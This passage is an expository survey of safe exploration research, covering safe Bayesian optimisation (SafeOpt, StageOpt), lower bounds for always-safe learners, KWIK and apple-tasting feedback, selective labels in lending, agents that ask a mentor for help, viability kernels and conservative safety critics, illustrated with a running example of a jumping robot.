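3. Find the expanders, the safe settings that could add a new one to the set if their true value were as high as their upper bound. For these, *u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h* for some *x′* outside the set.
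4. Among the maximisers and expanders, try the setting with the widest interval between *ℓ* and *u*, then update the model.

Suppose a robot is looking for the take-off angle that clears a fixed gap by the widest margin. Its clearance must not fall below zero and changes by at most 10 centimetres for every 5-degree change in the angle. The robot has shown that three angles are safe.

| Take-off angle | Clearance (bounds) | Potential maximiser? | Expander? |
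|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 4 to 8 cm | No | No |
| 35° | 16 to 19 cm | Yes | No |
| 40° | 6 to 14 cm | No | Yes |

An angle of 40° can't be the best, because even its upper bound is below the 16 centimetres guaranteed at 35°. SafeOpt tries it anyway, because its interval is the widest and a good result would show that 45° is safe. If the new bounds at 40° are 11 to 13 centimetres, the clearance at 45° must be at least 1 centimetre, and 45° joins the safe set. That angle might be better than 35°.

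Sui and colleagues define the reachable set as all the settings the learner could certify by repeating such steps after learning *f* to within *ε* on the settings already certified. No learner with that accuracy can prove that any setting outside this set is safe. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, SafeOpt tries only safe settings and, after a finite number of rounds, finds one within *ε* of the best reachable value. The number of rounds that guarantees this grows with the size of the reachable set and at least as fast as 1/*ε*², so halving *ε* at least quadruples it.

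The guarantee applies to average results. If the noise is only measurement error, the robot never falls. But if the jumps themselves vary, an angle with an average clearance just above zero counts as safe even though nearly half the jumps at that angle may fall short. The designers can allow for this by raising the threshold. If clearance is normally distributed, requiring an average of two standard deviations above zero reduces falls to about 2%.

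### How seeking reward can stop expansion

SafeOpt searches for the best setting and expands the safe set at the same time. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) separated the two tasks in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. Their algorithm, StageOpt, first expands the safe set and then looks for the best setting inside it. This suits problems where safety and performance are measured in different units, such as a patient's comfort and grip strength.

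StageOpt chose patterns of electrical stimulation for the spinal cord of one tetraplegic patient, over 564 trials in ten weeks. It tried no unsafe patterns, and after about 400 trials it had found a better pattern than the physicians' best choice. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials. A robot learning to jump with the same number of trials per week might need most of ten weeks just to find out which jumps it could safely attempt.

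Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, choose each trial by how much it would reveal about whether some other setting is safe. The calculation uses the Gaussian process directly and needs no Lipschitz constant. It also accounts for noise that differs between settings, which SafeOpt ignores when choosing trials. They prove that, with high probability, this rule eventually certifies the whole reachable set. To find the best setting as well, they combine it with a rule that selects trials for information about the highest achievable value.

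Used alone, that second rule can stop too early. In one of their examples, the best setting lies beyond the right-hand edge of the safe set, but the most promising setting inside the set is near the left-hand edge. A learner that tests only the most promising setting in the set keeps testing on the left instead of expanding the set to the right. In simulations, this learner did about as well as the full method when reward and safety were the same function, because reward often looked highest at the edge of the safe set. When reward and safety were unrelated, it did very badly.

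A robot rewarded only for distance covered could make the same mistake. If it has a route well within its limits, getting faster on that route will bring more reward than trying wider gaps, even if crossing a wider gap would open a much shorter route. Expanding the range of gaps it knows it can cross has to be a goal in its own right, although the robot may not need to find the whole boundary, as some experiments with simulated agents show.

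### Abilities that safe steps cannot reach

Suppose a robot can cross a gap by stepping over it slowly or by leaping at a run, but falls in at medium speeds. A robot that starts with slow steps and gradually speeds up can never discover the leap safely, because its safety margin shrinks to nothing before it reaches leaping speed. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues note that StageOpt may miss the best setting for this reason. The robot would understand its walking limits very well but might not know that it could leap.

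Data from elsewhere can help a safe search reach separate safe regions. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tune antennas in simulated mobile networks, where a poor starting set can leave a safe search stuck. Their algorithm finds the antenna that responded most like the new one when a different parameter was adjusted, and by default it borrows ten data points from that antenna. In their example, the borrowed data gave the search access to three separate safe regions. But the algorithm could classify unsafe tilts as safe if the two antennas respond alike to changes in beam width but differently to changes in tilt.

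The algorithm in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) tests a setting's upper confidence bound, instead of its lower bound, against the safety threshold. A setting can pass this test even if it is more likely to be unsafe than safe. This lets the learner jump across unsafe regions to reach separate safe ones without outside data, but it sometimes lands in an unsafe region.

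### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

All these methods infer the safety of an untried setting from its neighbours, so they need to know how quickly the margin can change. The robot whose margin equals its distance from the limit, with *L* set to 2, first steps 0.3 metres past its starting width, and its second step would take it to 0.45. If the margin drops by 5 metres per metre beyond 0.4, perhaps because the far side is outside the robot's map of the ground, then at 0.45 the margin is −0.05 and the robot falls. Its earlier measurements showed the margin shrinking by only 1 metre per metre, so it could not have predicted the steeper drop from them.

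Setting *L* to 10 would have prevented the fall, but it would also have slowed the robot down everywhere else. Safe data can show that *L* is too low, if the margin changes faster than expected inside the safe set, but not that it is high enough for places the robot has not been.

SafeOpt's confidence bounds depend on a similar number, an upper bound on the function's norm. The norm measures how irregular the function is relative to the kernel. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that a wrong norm bound led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. It concludes that engineers cannot currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice as long as safety relies on this bound. Its alternative uses a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise. Engineers may find these easier to judge, but they could also get them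 wrong.

In practice, users often choose these values from experience. Bottero and colleagues note that most replace the theoretical *β* with a constant. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) set the width of their bounds to two standard deviations and dropped the Lipschitz constant, letting the Gaussian process determine the safe set. In *BOATS*, Dharmaputra, Reckinger and colleagues (2024) applied SafeOpt to gas-turbine combustors. They fixed the kernel's settings from the start to represent the user's knowledge, because refitting them to new data can give poor results. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) presents a newer version with different uncertainty bounds but the same basic sets.

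Instead of relying on a fixed value, a learner can adjust its caution after each result. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) describes a method that shrinks the safe set when the violation rate is above a target and enlarges it when the rate is below. With a target of 5%, each violation raises the measure of caution by as much as 19 safe trials lower it. The learner can correct a wrong assumption this way, but it needs some violations to do so.

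The number of settings also matters. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) derives a number of trials that is enough to expand the safe set, and this number multiplies with each added setting. If ten trials are enough for one setting, the figure for six is a million. The paper's method needs far fewer in practice, partly because it assumes that most settings interact only in small groups. If that assumption is wrong, the safety bounds may be wrong too.

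### When safe data can never be enough

Better algorithms can't always solve these problems. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) considers a learner that must, with high probability, act safely in every round. The learner knows a class of possible safety rules but not which one is true, and it starts with some actions that are safe under all of them. After each action it gets a noisy reading of how close it came to breaking the rule. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best action that is always safe.

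Suppose the learner has a set of safe actions with these properties:

- Even if it knew the exact safety reading for every action in the set, each action outside would still be unsafe under some rule that fits those readings.
- The best safe action is outside the set and better than everything inside by at least *c* per round.

The learner can then never leave the set, so its regret after *T* rounds is at least *cT*. If *c* is 0.1, it loses at least 100 points in 1,000 rounds. Every learner that meets the safety requirement is trapped from the start, however clever or patient it is, whereas the patient robot in the earlier models had a small chance of falling into a trap.

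In a simple example from Sridharan and Yoo, the safety reading is an unknown weighted sum of the components of the action, and the only action known to be safe is zero. The reading at zero is the same whatever the weights are, so the learner can repeat that action forever without learning anything about them. The control engineers' system had the same problem with an input of zero, but their controllers were free to apply larger inputs.

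A slightly larger starting set changes the result. If every action up to some size *b* is safe, in all directions, the learner can measure how the reading changes in each direction. Because the rule is linear, the learner can use small actions to predict the effects of large ones. It works out which action would be best if the uncertain ones were safe, then shrinks that action until it is provably safe. With linear losses, its regret over *T* rounds grows no faster than roughly √*T*/*b*. A hundred times as many rounds raises this bound only about tenfold, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. Halving *b* roughly doubles the bound.

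More generally, Sridharan and Yoo show that learning can succeed when the safe actions are informative enough to make up for the reward they sacrifice. They also prove that some such condition is necessary in the long run. The problem is hard because every round must be safe. If violations only have to become negligible on average, the learner can try actions that might be safe and learn from its mistakes, which removes many of the difficulties. The theorem also does not allow for a mentor, whose answers could supply evidence that the safe actions do not.

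### The price of precision

Even when safe learning is possible, it takes longer. *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification* (Shang, Barlier and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner looking for the best of several options while avoiding unsafe ones. The paper's algorithm needs extra trials for an initial period of forced exploration, before it knows enough about the safety rule.

Staying safe slows learning much more when the learner starts with little room for error. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) analyses agents that begin with a safe policy and must stay safe in every episode. If that policy is safe by a margin of *ξ*, the bound on regret includes an unavoidable term proportional to 1/*ξ*², so halving the margin quadruples that term. The paper also cites a result that, in smaller problems, the minimum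 amount of data needed grows faster with task length under strict safety than when small violations are allowed.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that results promising zero violations generally assume that the agent knows this margin in advance and that no single violation can be arbitrarily bad. An agent can sometimes measure the margin itself. In *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner repeats its safe policy until it has a conservative estimate of the margin, then uses the estimate to explore without violations. This would be like a robot jumping the same easy gap many times, which looks overly cautious, to find out how much wider the next gap can be.

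Locating a limit precisely can take many trials even if failures are harmless. Suppose a robot should attempt only jumps that succeed at least 90% of the time. If its true success rate at some width is 91%, it needs about 3,600 jumps before the difference from 90% is twice the standard error. If its true rate is 95%, it needs roughly 140, using the same standard deviation. The 3,600 jumps would include more than 300 failures, so an agent can't locate a limit defined by a success rate this precisely from pass/fail results without failing often.

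*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) proves a similar lower bound for agents that act over many steps and must limit the probability of harm. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to find an exactly safe policy grows as 1/*ρ*², where *ρ* measures how far inside the limit a policy can stay. This holds even if the learner can test any action in any state in a simulator, so it still needs many attempts near the boundary even when failed attempts do no damage.

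*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) calculates how many times a learner must take unsafe actions at the edge of the region it can safely reach before it can identify them as unsafe. The number is higher for actions that break the safety limit only slightly or that seldom lead to danger. By this measure, an action that leads to an unsafe state once in a hundred attempts takes a hundred times as many attempts to rule out as one that always leads there.

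## Theorems on agents that decline to act or ask for help

The agents in those theorems could choose what to test and work outwards from tasks they had already mastered. Many agents can't choose the cases they face. A lender has to answer whoever applies, and a robot on a building site meets gaps in the order they appear on its route. These agents can only act or hold back, and what they learn from holding back depends on whether they find out what would have happened if they had acted.

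### One cautious rule, two kinds of feedback

Suppose a robot can clear any gap up to 0.8 metres wide, but none wider. It knows only that its limit is 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 metres. Gaps of these five widths turn up equally often. The robot is cautious, so it jumps only if it would clear the gap under every limit it has not ruled out.

With one-sided feedback, the robot jumps only the 0.5-metre gaps. It clears them all, which is consistent with every possible limit, so it never rules one out. It therefore always refuses gaps of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 metres, which make up three fifths of the gaps it meets, even though it could clear them.

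Now suppose that whenever the robot holds back, someone tells it truthfully whether it would have cleared the gap.

| Gap | What the robot does | What it is told or sees | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m | Holds back | It would have cleared it | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| 0.9 m | Holds back | It would have fallen | 0.7, 0.8 |
| 0.6 m | Jumps | It clears it | 0.7, 0.8 |
| 0.8 m | Holds back | It would have cleared it | 0.8 |

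After holding back three times, the robot knows its limit exactly, and it has never fallen.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) introduced this second protocol. For each input, the learner either makes a prediction, which must be accurate, or says "I don't know" and then observes the right answer. A single wrong prediction fails the whole run, and the number of "I don't know" responses must stay below a fixed bound. The robot's rule is the paper's enumeration algorithm. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner with five hypotheses says it at most four times.

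In the paper's example, a bar owner wants to predict which groups of regulars will fight, where one regular starts fights and another prevents them. With ten regulars, there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times.

### Where the answer comes from

Li and colleagues had in mind algorithms such as R-max, which learn about an unknown action by trying it. In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly travels from a start to a goal by one of three paths. The cost of each stretch of path depends on three unknown weights. The agent first takes the middle path, which costs 13. It then fits a plausible set of weights to what it saw and estimates that each of the other paths costs 14, so it stays on the middle path for ever and never discovers that the top path costs 12.

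An agent that tracks what it knows would notice that its data don't cover one stretch of the top path. It would provisionally assume that this stretch is free, try the path and find the better route. An agent that assumed the worst about it would have stayed where it was. Recognising a gap in one's knowledge therefore doesn't fill it. A cautious agent that won't try the action itself needs another source of answers, such as a mentor, a simulator or, for a language model in training, the developer's answer key.

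Even with such a source, a learner that must never be wrong may have to abstain very often. Suppose a lock has 20 switches and opens in exactly one position. A learner that always predicts "it won't open" makes at most one mistake, but a learner that is allowed no mistakes might have to say "I don't know" 1,048,575 times, because, as *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) explains, it can't be certain until it has searched almost every position. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the framework as the case where errors carry an infinite penalty and abstaining carries a finite one.

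Random outcomes increase the number of answers needed, just as they increased the number of jumps. Under Li and colleagues' bound for a biased coin, 738 answers are enough to estimate a robot's success rate at one width to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

### Learning when only action is informative

Learning theorists call one-sided feedback "apple tasting". In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) describe a shopper who finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it. In an older version, from *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015), a worker instead tastes every apple he discards but none that he sends to market. Discarding an apple is then both careful and informative, so a worker who discards too many good apples will soon notice.

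The shopper has to eat some bad apples to learn, but not many. Suppose there are 10,000 apples, 100 each of 100 kinds, and each kind is either all good or all bad. Rejecting everything could mean missing 10,000 good apples. Eating one of each kind shows which kinds are good, with at most 100 bad bites. Skipping a kind saves at most one bad bite and risks missing 100 good apples, so the shopper can't do much better. The worst-case loss here is the square root of the number of apples, and this pattern holds generally. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) places apple tasting in a class of "easy" problems, where the best achievable regret over *T* rounds grows in proportion to √*T*.

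Letting the learner choose the order of cases also helps. *Apple Tasting* (2023) considers a learner that must judge cases as an adversary presents them, whereas Devale and colleagues let the learner pick which case to judge next. They prove that the number of mistakes over *n* cases then stays bounded, grows no faster than log *n*, grows roughly as √*n*, or grows in proportion to *n*, depending on the set of rules that might be true.

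A robot with a sharp limit belongs to the first group. If it can choose its gaps, it starts with the narrowest, moves on to wider ones and stops after its first fall, so it makes one mistake however many gaps there are. If the gaps arrive widest first, it may have to fall many times or refuse gaps it could have cleared.

### Lenders who never see what they refused

A lender never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it also affects employers and judges who decide on bail. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out the best policy for the simplest case, in which the lender can't tell applicants apart. A repaid loan gains *1 − c* and a default loses *c*, so lending is profitable on average if the repayment rate is above *c*.

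If the lender discounts the future, the best policy is to lend whenever the estimated repayment rate is above a cut-off. The cut-off starts below *c* and rises towards it as evidence accumulates. Early on, the lender should accept some applicants it expects to lose money on, because seeing whether they repay will inform many later decisions.

Suppose *c* is 0.8, each applicant counts for 99% as much as the one before, and the lender starts with a uniform prior. It estimates a 50% chance of repayment, so it expects to lose 0.3 on the first loan but should still make it. If the borrower defaults, the estimate falls to a third and the lender should stop lending for good. This will happen one time in ten even if 90% of applicants would repay. As with the patient jumping robot, patience makes this outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out.

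Wei proves that a lender that cares only about its average return over an infinite future should always accept applicants with some positive probability, whatever it has seen so far. Wei also cites a related result by Kilbertus and colleagues for applicants who differ from one another. They show that policies trained on the records of a policy with a fixed cut-off may never become optimal, but that a policy that accepts some applicants at random supplies the evidence those records lack.

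### When decisions change the applicants

Lending decisions can also change the people who apply. Applicants may work on whatever the lender seems to reward, and a loan can improve or damage someone's credit. If the lender could see every applicant's outcome and people responded mildly enough, retraining on the latest data would settle on a stable model. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining can fail badly when the lender sees only the outcomes of people it accepted.

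The proof uses a population in which everyone would repay. Nine in ten applicants belong to one type and the rest to another. The lender's model has a single adjustable number, which raises the smaller group's score by as much as it lowers the larger group's. With full data, training sets this number to zero and the lender accepts everybody. But if the number starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only the smaller group. It sees that all of them repay, and retraining pushes the number to its maximum. The model then gives the lowest score it can to 90% of the population, all of whom would have repaid. The applicants' behaviour never changed, so selective labels alone caused the error.

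The paper's remedy is to assume a range of possible repayment rates for rejected applicants and train against the worst case within it. The range comes from similar applicants whom the lender accepted in earlier rounds. In a simulation based on credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds, the average width of this range fell to about 0.08. The resulting model stayed closer to one trained on everyone's outcomes than any alternative tested did.

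This method requires a limit on how quickly repayment rates can change between similar applicants, much as SafeOpt requires one for safety. A lender with a fixed cut-off can't estimate that limit from accepted applicants alone. The main experiments assumed it was known. In a further experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random, so the lender still had to lend to some people it would normally refuse.

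### Exploration that cannot be undone

Some mistakes end an agent's learning. Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can get back to any state from any other. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, asked what happens without that assumption. They studied asymptotically optimal agents. In any environment a computer could simulate, such an agent eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This standard is lenient, because an agent stuck in a pit meets it if no action would improve its situation.

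Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, be either destroyed or incapacitated. An incapacitated agent has permanently lost any recognisable opportunity to destroy itself, which for a capable agent in the real world would mean losing much of its other ability too. The theorem assumes only that the real environment never offers near-maximum reward that lasts for ever.

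The proof depends on possibilities that experience can't rule out. Suppose a robot has jumped off a ledge ten times, with poor results. In some conceivable world consistent with everything it has seen, an eleventh jump leads to maximum reward from then on. Never jumping again would be suboptimal in that world, so an agent that must become optimal in every world has to jump again. The same argument applies after the eleventh jump and every later one. If each jump carries a 1% risk of destruction, the chance of surviving 500 jumps is under 1%, and with endless jumps it falls to zero.

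One of the paper's authors had encountered this problem as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and did not test it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question.

An agent that weighs the likely benefits of exploration against its downsides can decide to stop exploring, as the patient jumping robot could. In an example from the paper, one action always gives half a point, and another gives nothing but might start giving a full point at some unknown time. The second action is worth trying at the beginning, but after a failed attempt at step 100 it is not worth trying again. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

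### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an alternative agent called Mentee, which hands control to a mentor whenever it would otherwise explore. The mentor chooses the action, and Mentee observes the result. The more Mentee expects to learn from mentoring, the more likely it is to ask for it. Because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it has a limited amount to learn, and Cohen and colleagues prove that its probability of asking tends to zero. They also prove that its expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's.

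Mentee was tested in a simulated grid of 100 cells, where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Across 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Only Mentee's exploration is safe by design. It can still destroy itself while acting on its own judgement if it generalises wrongly from what it has seen.

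Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, dealt with that danger by making the agent pessimistic. Their agent keeps a set of the most probable models of the world, large enough to cover, say, 95% of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case performance across them. Since this discourages it from trying anything new, it too relies on a mentor for exploration, and the rate of its requests also falls toward zero. If the agent is pessimistic enough, then with high probability it will never be the first to cause any event in a broad class chosen by its designers. The designers don't have to list the events they fear, but the exact calculation is intractable.

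### Asking for ever, or almost certain disaster

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how much help an agent needs when it faces a series of situations and in each one either acts or asks a mentor. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's overall chance of survival. The agent never observes these probabilities, and its only feedback is what the mentor does when asked.

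They first prove that, in general, if the agent's rate of asking for help falls to zero, its worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1 over a long enough period, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose situations are points on a line divided into 10,000 sections. In each section either "left" or "right" is the safe action, and the answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Each wrong action has an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 times in a million rounds has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. It will make about 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

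The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One technical condition is that situations are not too concentrated and the class has finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of situations for which the class allows every possible combination of choices. In the example above, every section had its own independent answer, so the VC dimension grew with the number of sections.

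For learnable classes, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose total regret and rate of asking both tend to zero as the number of rounds grows. Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and usually picks one at random according to these weights, which gives a proposed action.
2. Occasionally, at random, it asks the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree with the answer.
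3. Otherwise it applies a familiarity test. Among stored situations in which it asked for help and the mentor took the proposed action, it finds the one most similar to the present. If even that one is further away than a set threshold, it asks the mentor and stores the answer.
4. If the situation passes the test, it takes the proposed action.

Suppose the mentor has jumped a 0.60-metre gap and taken a detour around a 0.80-metre one, and the threshold is 5 centimetres. If the robot proposes to jump a 0.62-metre gap, it goes ahead, because the mentor jumped a gap only 2 centimetres narrower. If it proposes to jump a 0.77-metre gap, it asks for help, because the only mentor action within 5 centimetres is the detour at 0.80 metres, which supports only another detour.

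The weights keep wrong actions rare, and the familiarity test keeps each one from being very dangerous. This works only if an action that the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe as the mentor's choice in a similar one. Unlike the robot that had to know *L*, the agent does not need to know how quickly the action can become less safe as the situations become less similar, but it must be able to measure how similar two situations are.

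### The 2025 extension

In the 2024 model, the agent's actions can influence which situations it meets, but its regret compares it with a mentor facing those same situations. That regret therefore leaves out any loss from getting into worse situations than the mentor would have reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also counts this loss, by comparing the agent with a mentor that starts in the same state and follows its own path. The agent earns reward in a world with infinitely many states, where an action can permanently close off some of them and nobody resets the agent after a mistake. Without help, it might have to choose between two doors it cannot tell apart, one leading to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever.

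The paper proves that an agent with a mentor can keep both its total requests for help and its total loss of reward growing more slowly than the number of steps. The proof shows that an algorithm that reliably avoids catastrophe, whatever counts as catastrophe, also keeps the agent in states nearly as good as those the mentor would have reached. If the total catastrophe regret over *T* steps is *R*, the total loss of reward is at most *(T + 1)R*. Because *R* tends to zero as *T* grows, the loss per step does too.

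Requests for help may become less frequent only very slowly. With *n* features describing each state, the bound on requests over *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power *(2n + 1)/(2n + 2)*. Ignoring constants, a million steps would allow about 32,000 requests with one feature but more than 500,000 with ten. The 2025 paper also acknowledges that it assumes a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

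### What such an agent knows about itself

All of these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. Suppose the robot can jump gaps of up to 0.8 metres, but its mentor takes a detour at every gap wider than 0.5 metres. A robot that copies the mentor perfectly has zero regret and eventually almost stops asking for help, yet it may never learn that it can jump gaps between 0.5 and 0.8 metres.

With the algorithms of Plaut and colleagues, the robot learns to predict well what the mentor would do at a 0.7-metre gap, but it doesn't learn to estimate its own chance of clearing the gap. The mentor's detour is weak evidence of that chance, because when falls do enough damage, a well-informed mentor will refuse both a jump that would succeed 85% of the time and one that would always fail. The mentor may also be wrong about what the robot can do.

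Mentee can learn more, because it sees the results when the mentor acts through it. If the mentor steers the robot over a 0.7-metre gap, the robot gets direct evidence that its body can make the jump. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's predictions become accurate both for the mentor's actions and for Mentee's own policy. They prove nothing comparable for actions that neither Mentee nor the mentor takes. Mentee might still try a wider gap if its model predicts that the jump will be worthwhile, which is one way it could outperform its mentor, but its guarantees would hold even if it never tried.

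The pessimistic agent's safety guarantee itself leads to this kind of ignorance. Suppose the guarantee covers the event "the robot jumps a gap wider than 0.5 metres", and this has never happened. A sufficiently pessimistic robot will then probably never jump such a gap unless the mentor makes it happen first.

A bolder mentor would therefore help the robot learn its limits. Plaut and colleagues cite Kosoy's 2019 result that an agent in a world with finitely many states can approach optimal reward even with a mediocre mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. For the robot, such a mentor would sometimes attempt a 0.8-metre gap where a fall does no lasting harm. An agent could also learn from its own minor accidents, as a person becomes more careful about food after food poisoning, but Plaut and colleagues leave that for future work.

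## Experiments with robots and simulated agents under safety constraints

Most experiments on safe exploration report how often the agent failed and how much reward it earned. Researchers can't use those numbers to distinguish a robot that knows its limits from one that has stayed far inside them, because neither falls. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare the actions an agent treats as safe with the actions that are safe. In a simple enough simulation, they can find out which actions are safe by trying them all.

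### States from which failure can still be avoided

A robot's failure can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a robot that reaches the edge of a gap too fast to stop but too slow to jump across is still upright, but it will fall whatever it does. The viability kernel is the set of all states from which an agent can still avoid failure forever.

*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the kernel with a spaceship that has five possible positions. At position 5 it has crashed. At position 4 it is still flying, but gravity is too strong for its thrusters, so it can't avoid crashing. Positions 1, 2 and 3 make up the kernel, although at position 3 only one of the ship's three actions keeps it from crashing eventually. The kernel depends on the agent as well as the world, since stronger thrusters could bring position 4 inside it. The kernel describes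 what the ship could do with the best possible control, which may be more than its present controller can manage.

The paper's safety measure counts the actions at each state that keep the agent inside the kernel, so position 3 scores 1 and position 4 scores 0. The agent learns these scores by acting. An action that ends in a crash scores 0, and any other action gets the current score of the state it leads to. Once every action at position 4 has ended in a crash, position 4 scores 0, and so does any action that leads there, so the agent learns to avoid actions that lead to a crash only later. A Gaussian process, the kind of model SafeOpt uses, extends the scores to similar states and actions. Among the actions that are probably safe, the agent then tries the one whose score is most uncertain.

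Heim and colleagues tested this on a version of the spaceship with continuous positions and thrusts, and gave it a deliberately poor starting estimate. After 250 actions, about 20 of which ended in failure, the learned safe set was close to the true one. They also simulated a simple running robot that chooses the angle of its leg before each landing. The robot learned a slightly cautious but nearly complete safe set in 500 actions, about 40 of which ended in failure.

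The running robot learned most edges of its safe set with few or no failures. The number of safe actions shrinks gradually near these edges, so the robot can infer where they are, much as the jumping robot did when it measured its margin on each jump. One edge was abrupt because the robot's foot would have started underground beyond it, and the algorithm needed many failures to learn that edge.

### Being right only where it matters

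An agent may not need to know its whole safe set. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) studied an agent that already has a controller for its task and needs a constraint to keep that controller safe. Whenever the controller selects a forbidden action, the agent takes the nearest allowed action instead.

Suppose a robot clears a gap at any run-up speed from 3 to 5 metres per second, but its controller selects 2.5. The nearest speed that works is 3, which is 0.5 away. The constraint has to allow 3 and forbid all failing speeds within 0.5 of 2.5, which are those from 2 up to but not including 3. Massiani and colleagues call these actions the critical set. It doesn't matter whether the constraint classifies 4.5 or 6.5 correctly, because with this controller the robot will never run at those speeds.

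They prove in general that, when a constraint allows the best safe action, the agent behaves exactly as it would with a perfect constraint if and only if the constraint excludes the critical set. The constraint can forbid other safe actions, or allow other unsafe ones, without changing the agent's behaviour. The agent also needs no separate exploration to find the critical set, because if the constraint wrongly allows a critical action, the agent will take it, fail, and learn to exclude it.

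Massiani and colleagues demonstrated this with another simulated hovership, which chose its thrust once a second. They began with a cautious constraint and ran 20 episodes of at most ten steps each. In 196 samples the ship failed four times, the last in the fifteenth episode. Its final thrust differed from the best safe choice by 2% of the available range on average and by 10% at most. Yet the constraint underestimated the set of safe actions by 43%.

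They then replaced the controller with one that picked thrusts at random. Every unsafe action now belonged to the critical set, because the controller might select any of them. After 197 samples, almost the same amount of experience as before, the constraint fell short of the true safe set by only 9%. The ship learned far more about its limits because its controller selected a wider range of actions. The paper does not state how many failures this took.

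### When the goals change

The first hovership flew almost as well as it safely could, even though it misjudged more than two fifths of its safe actions. Good performance on one task is therefore weak evidence that an agent knows its own limits, and its errors can matter once it is given a different task.

Suppose the jumping robot's constraint allows speeds from 3 to 3.5 metres per second and, wrongly, all speeds of 6 or more. This error has no effect while the controller commands a speed of 2.5. The table shows what happens if a new task makes the controller command a different speed.

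| Speed the controller asks for | Would that speed clear the gap? | What the constraint does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m/s | No | Changes it to 3 m/s | The robot clears the gap |
| 4.5 m/s | Yes | Changes it to 3.5 m/s | The robot clears the gap, but more slowly than it could |
| 6.5 m/s | No | Allows it | The robot falls |

If the robot is still learning, a fall at 6.5 will correct the constraint. Repeated success at 3.5 can extend the allowed range towards 4.5, if the learner assumes that similar speeds have similar results. But if the designers froze the constraint before deployment, the robot will keep making both errors. Massiani and colleagues point out that the critical set moves when the controller changes, and that researchers don't yet know how much more experience the agent then needs.

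Designers could prepare for this by training the agent on many different goals, including some it will never have to pursue. The random controller is an extreme version of that approach.

### Safety critics

Trying every action to find the true safe set is impractical for a robot with many joints. Researchers can instead train a safety critic, a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a critic trained to overestimate this risk. Training raises the critic's estimates for actions that the current policy favours and lowers them for actions already in the agent's records, so it overestimates risk most for actions that the policy favours but the agent has seldom tried. Before each step, the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions from its policy and takes the one with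 the lowest estimated risk.

The tests used five simulated tasks, including steering a car around traps, pushing an upright block without toppling it and making a four-legged robot walk. The critic cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods, and the agents earned similar or greater rewards. When the designers set a stricter limit on the probability of failure, the agents failed less often but improved more slowly. The agents still failed quite a few times even with a limit of zero, because the critic was inaccurate early in training.

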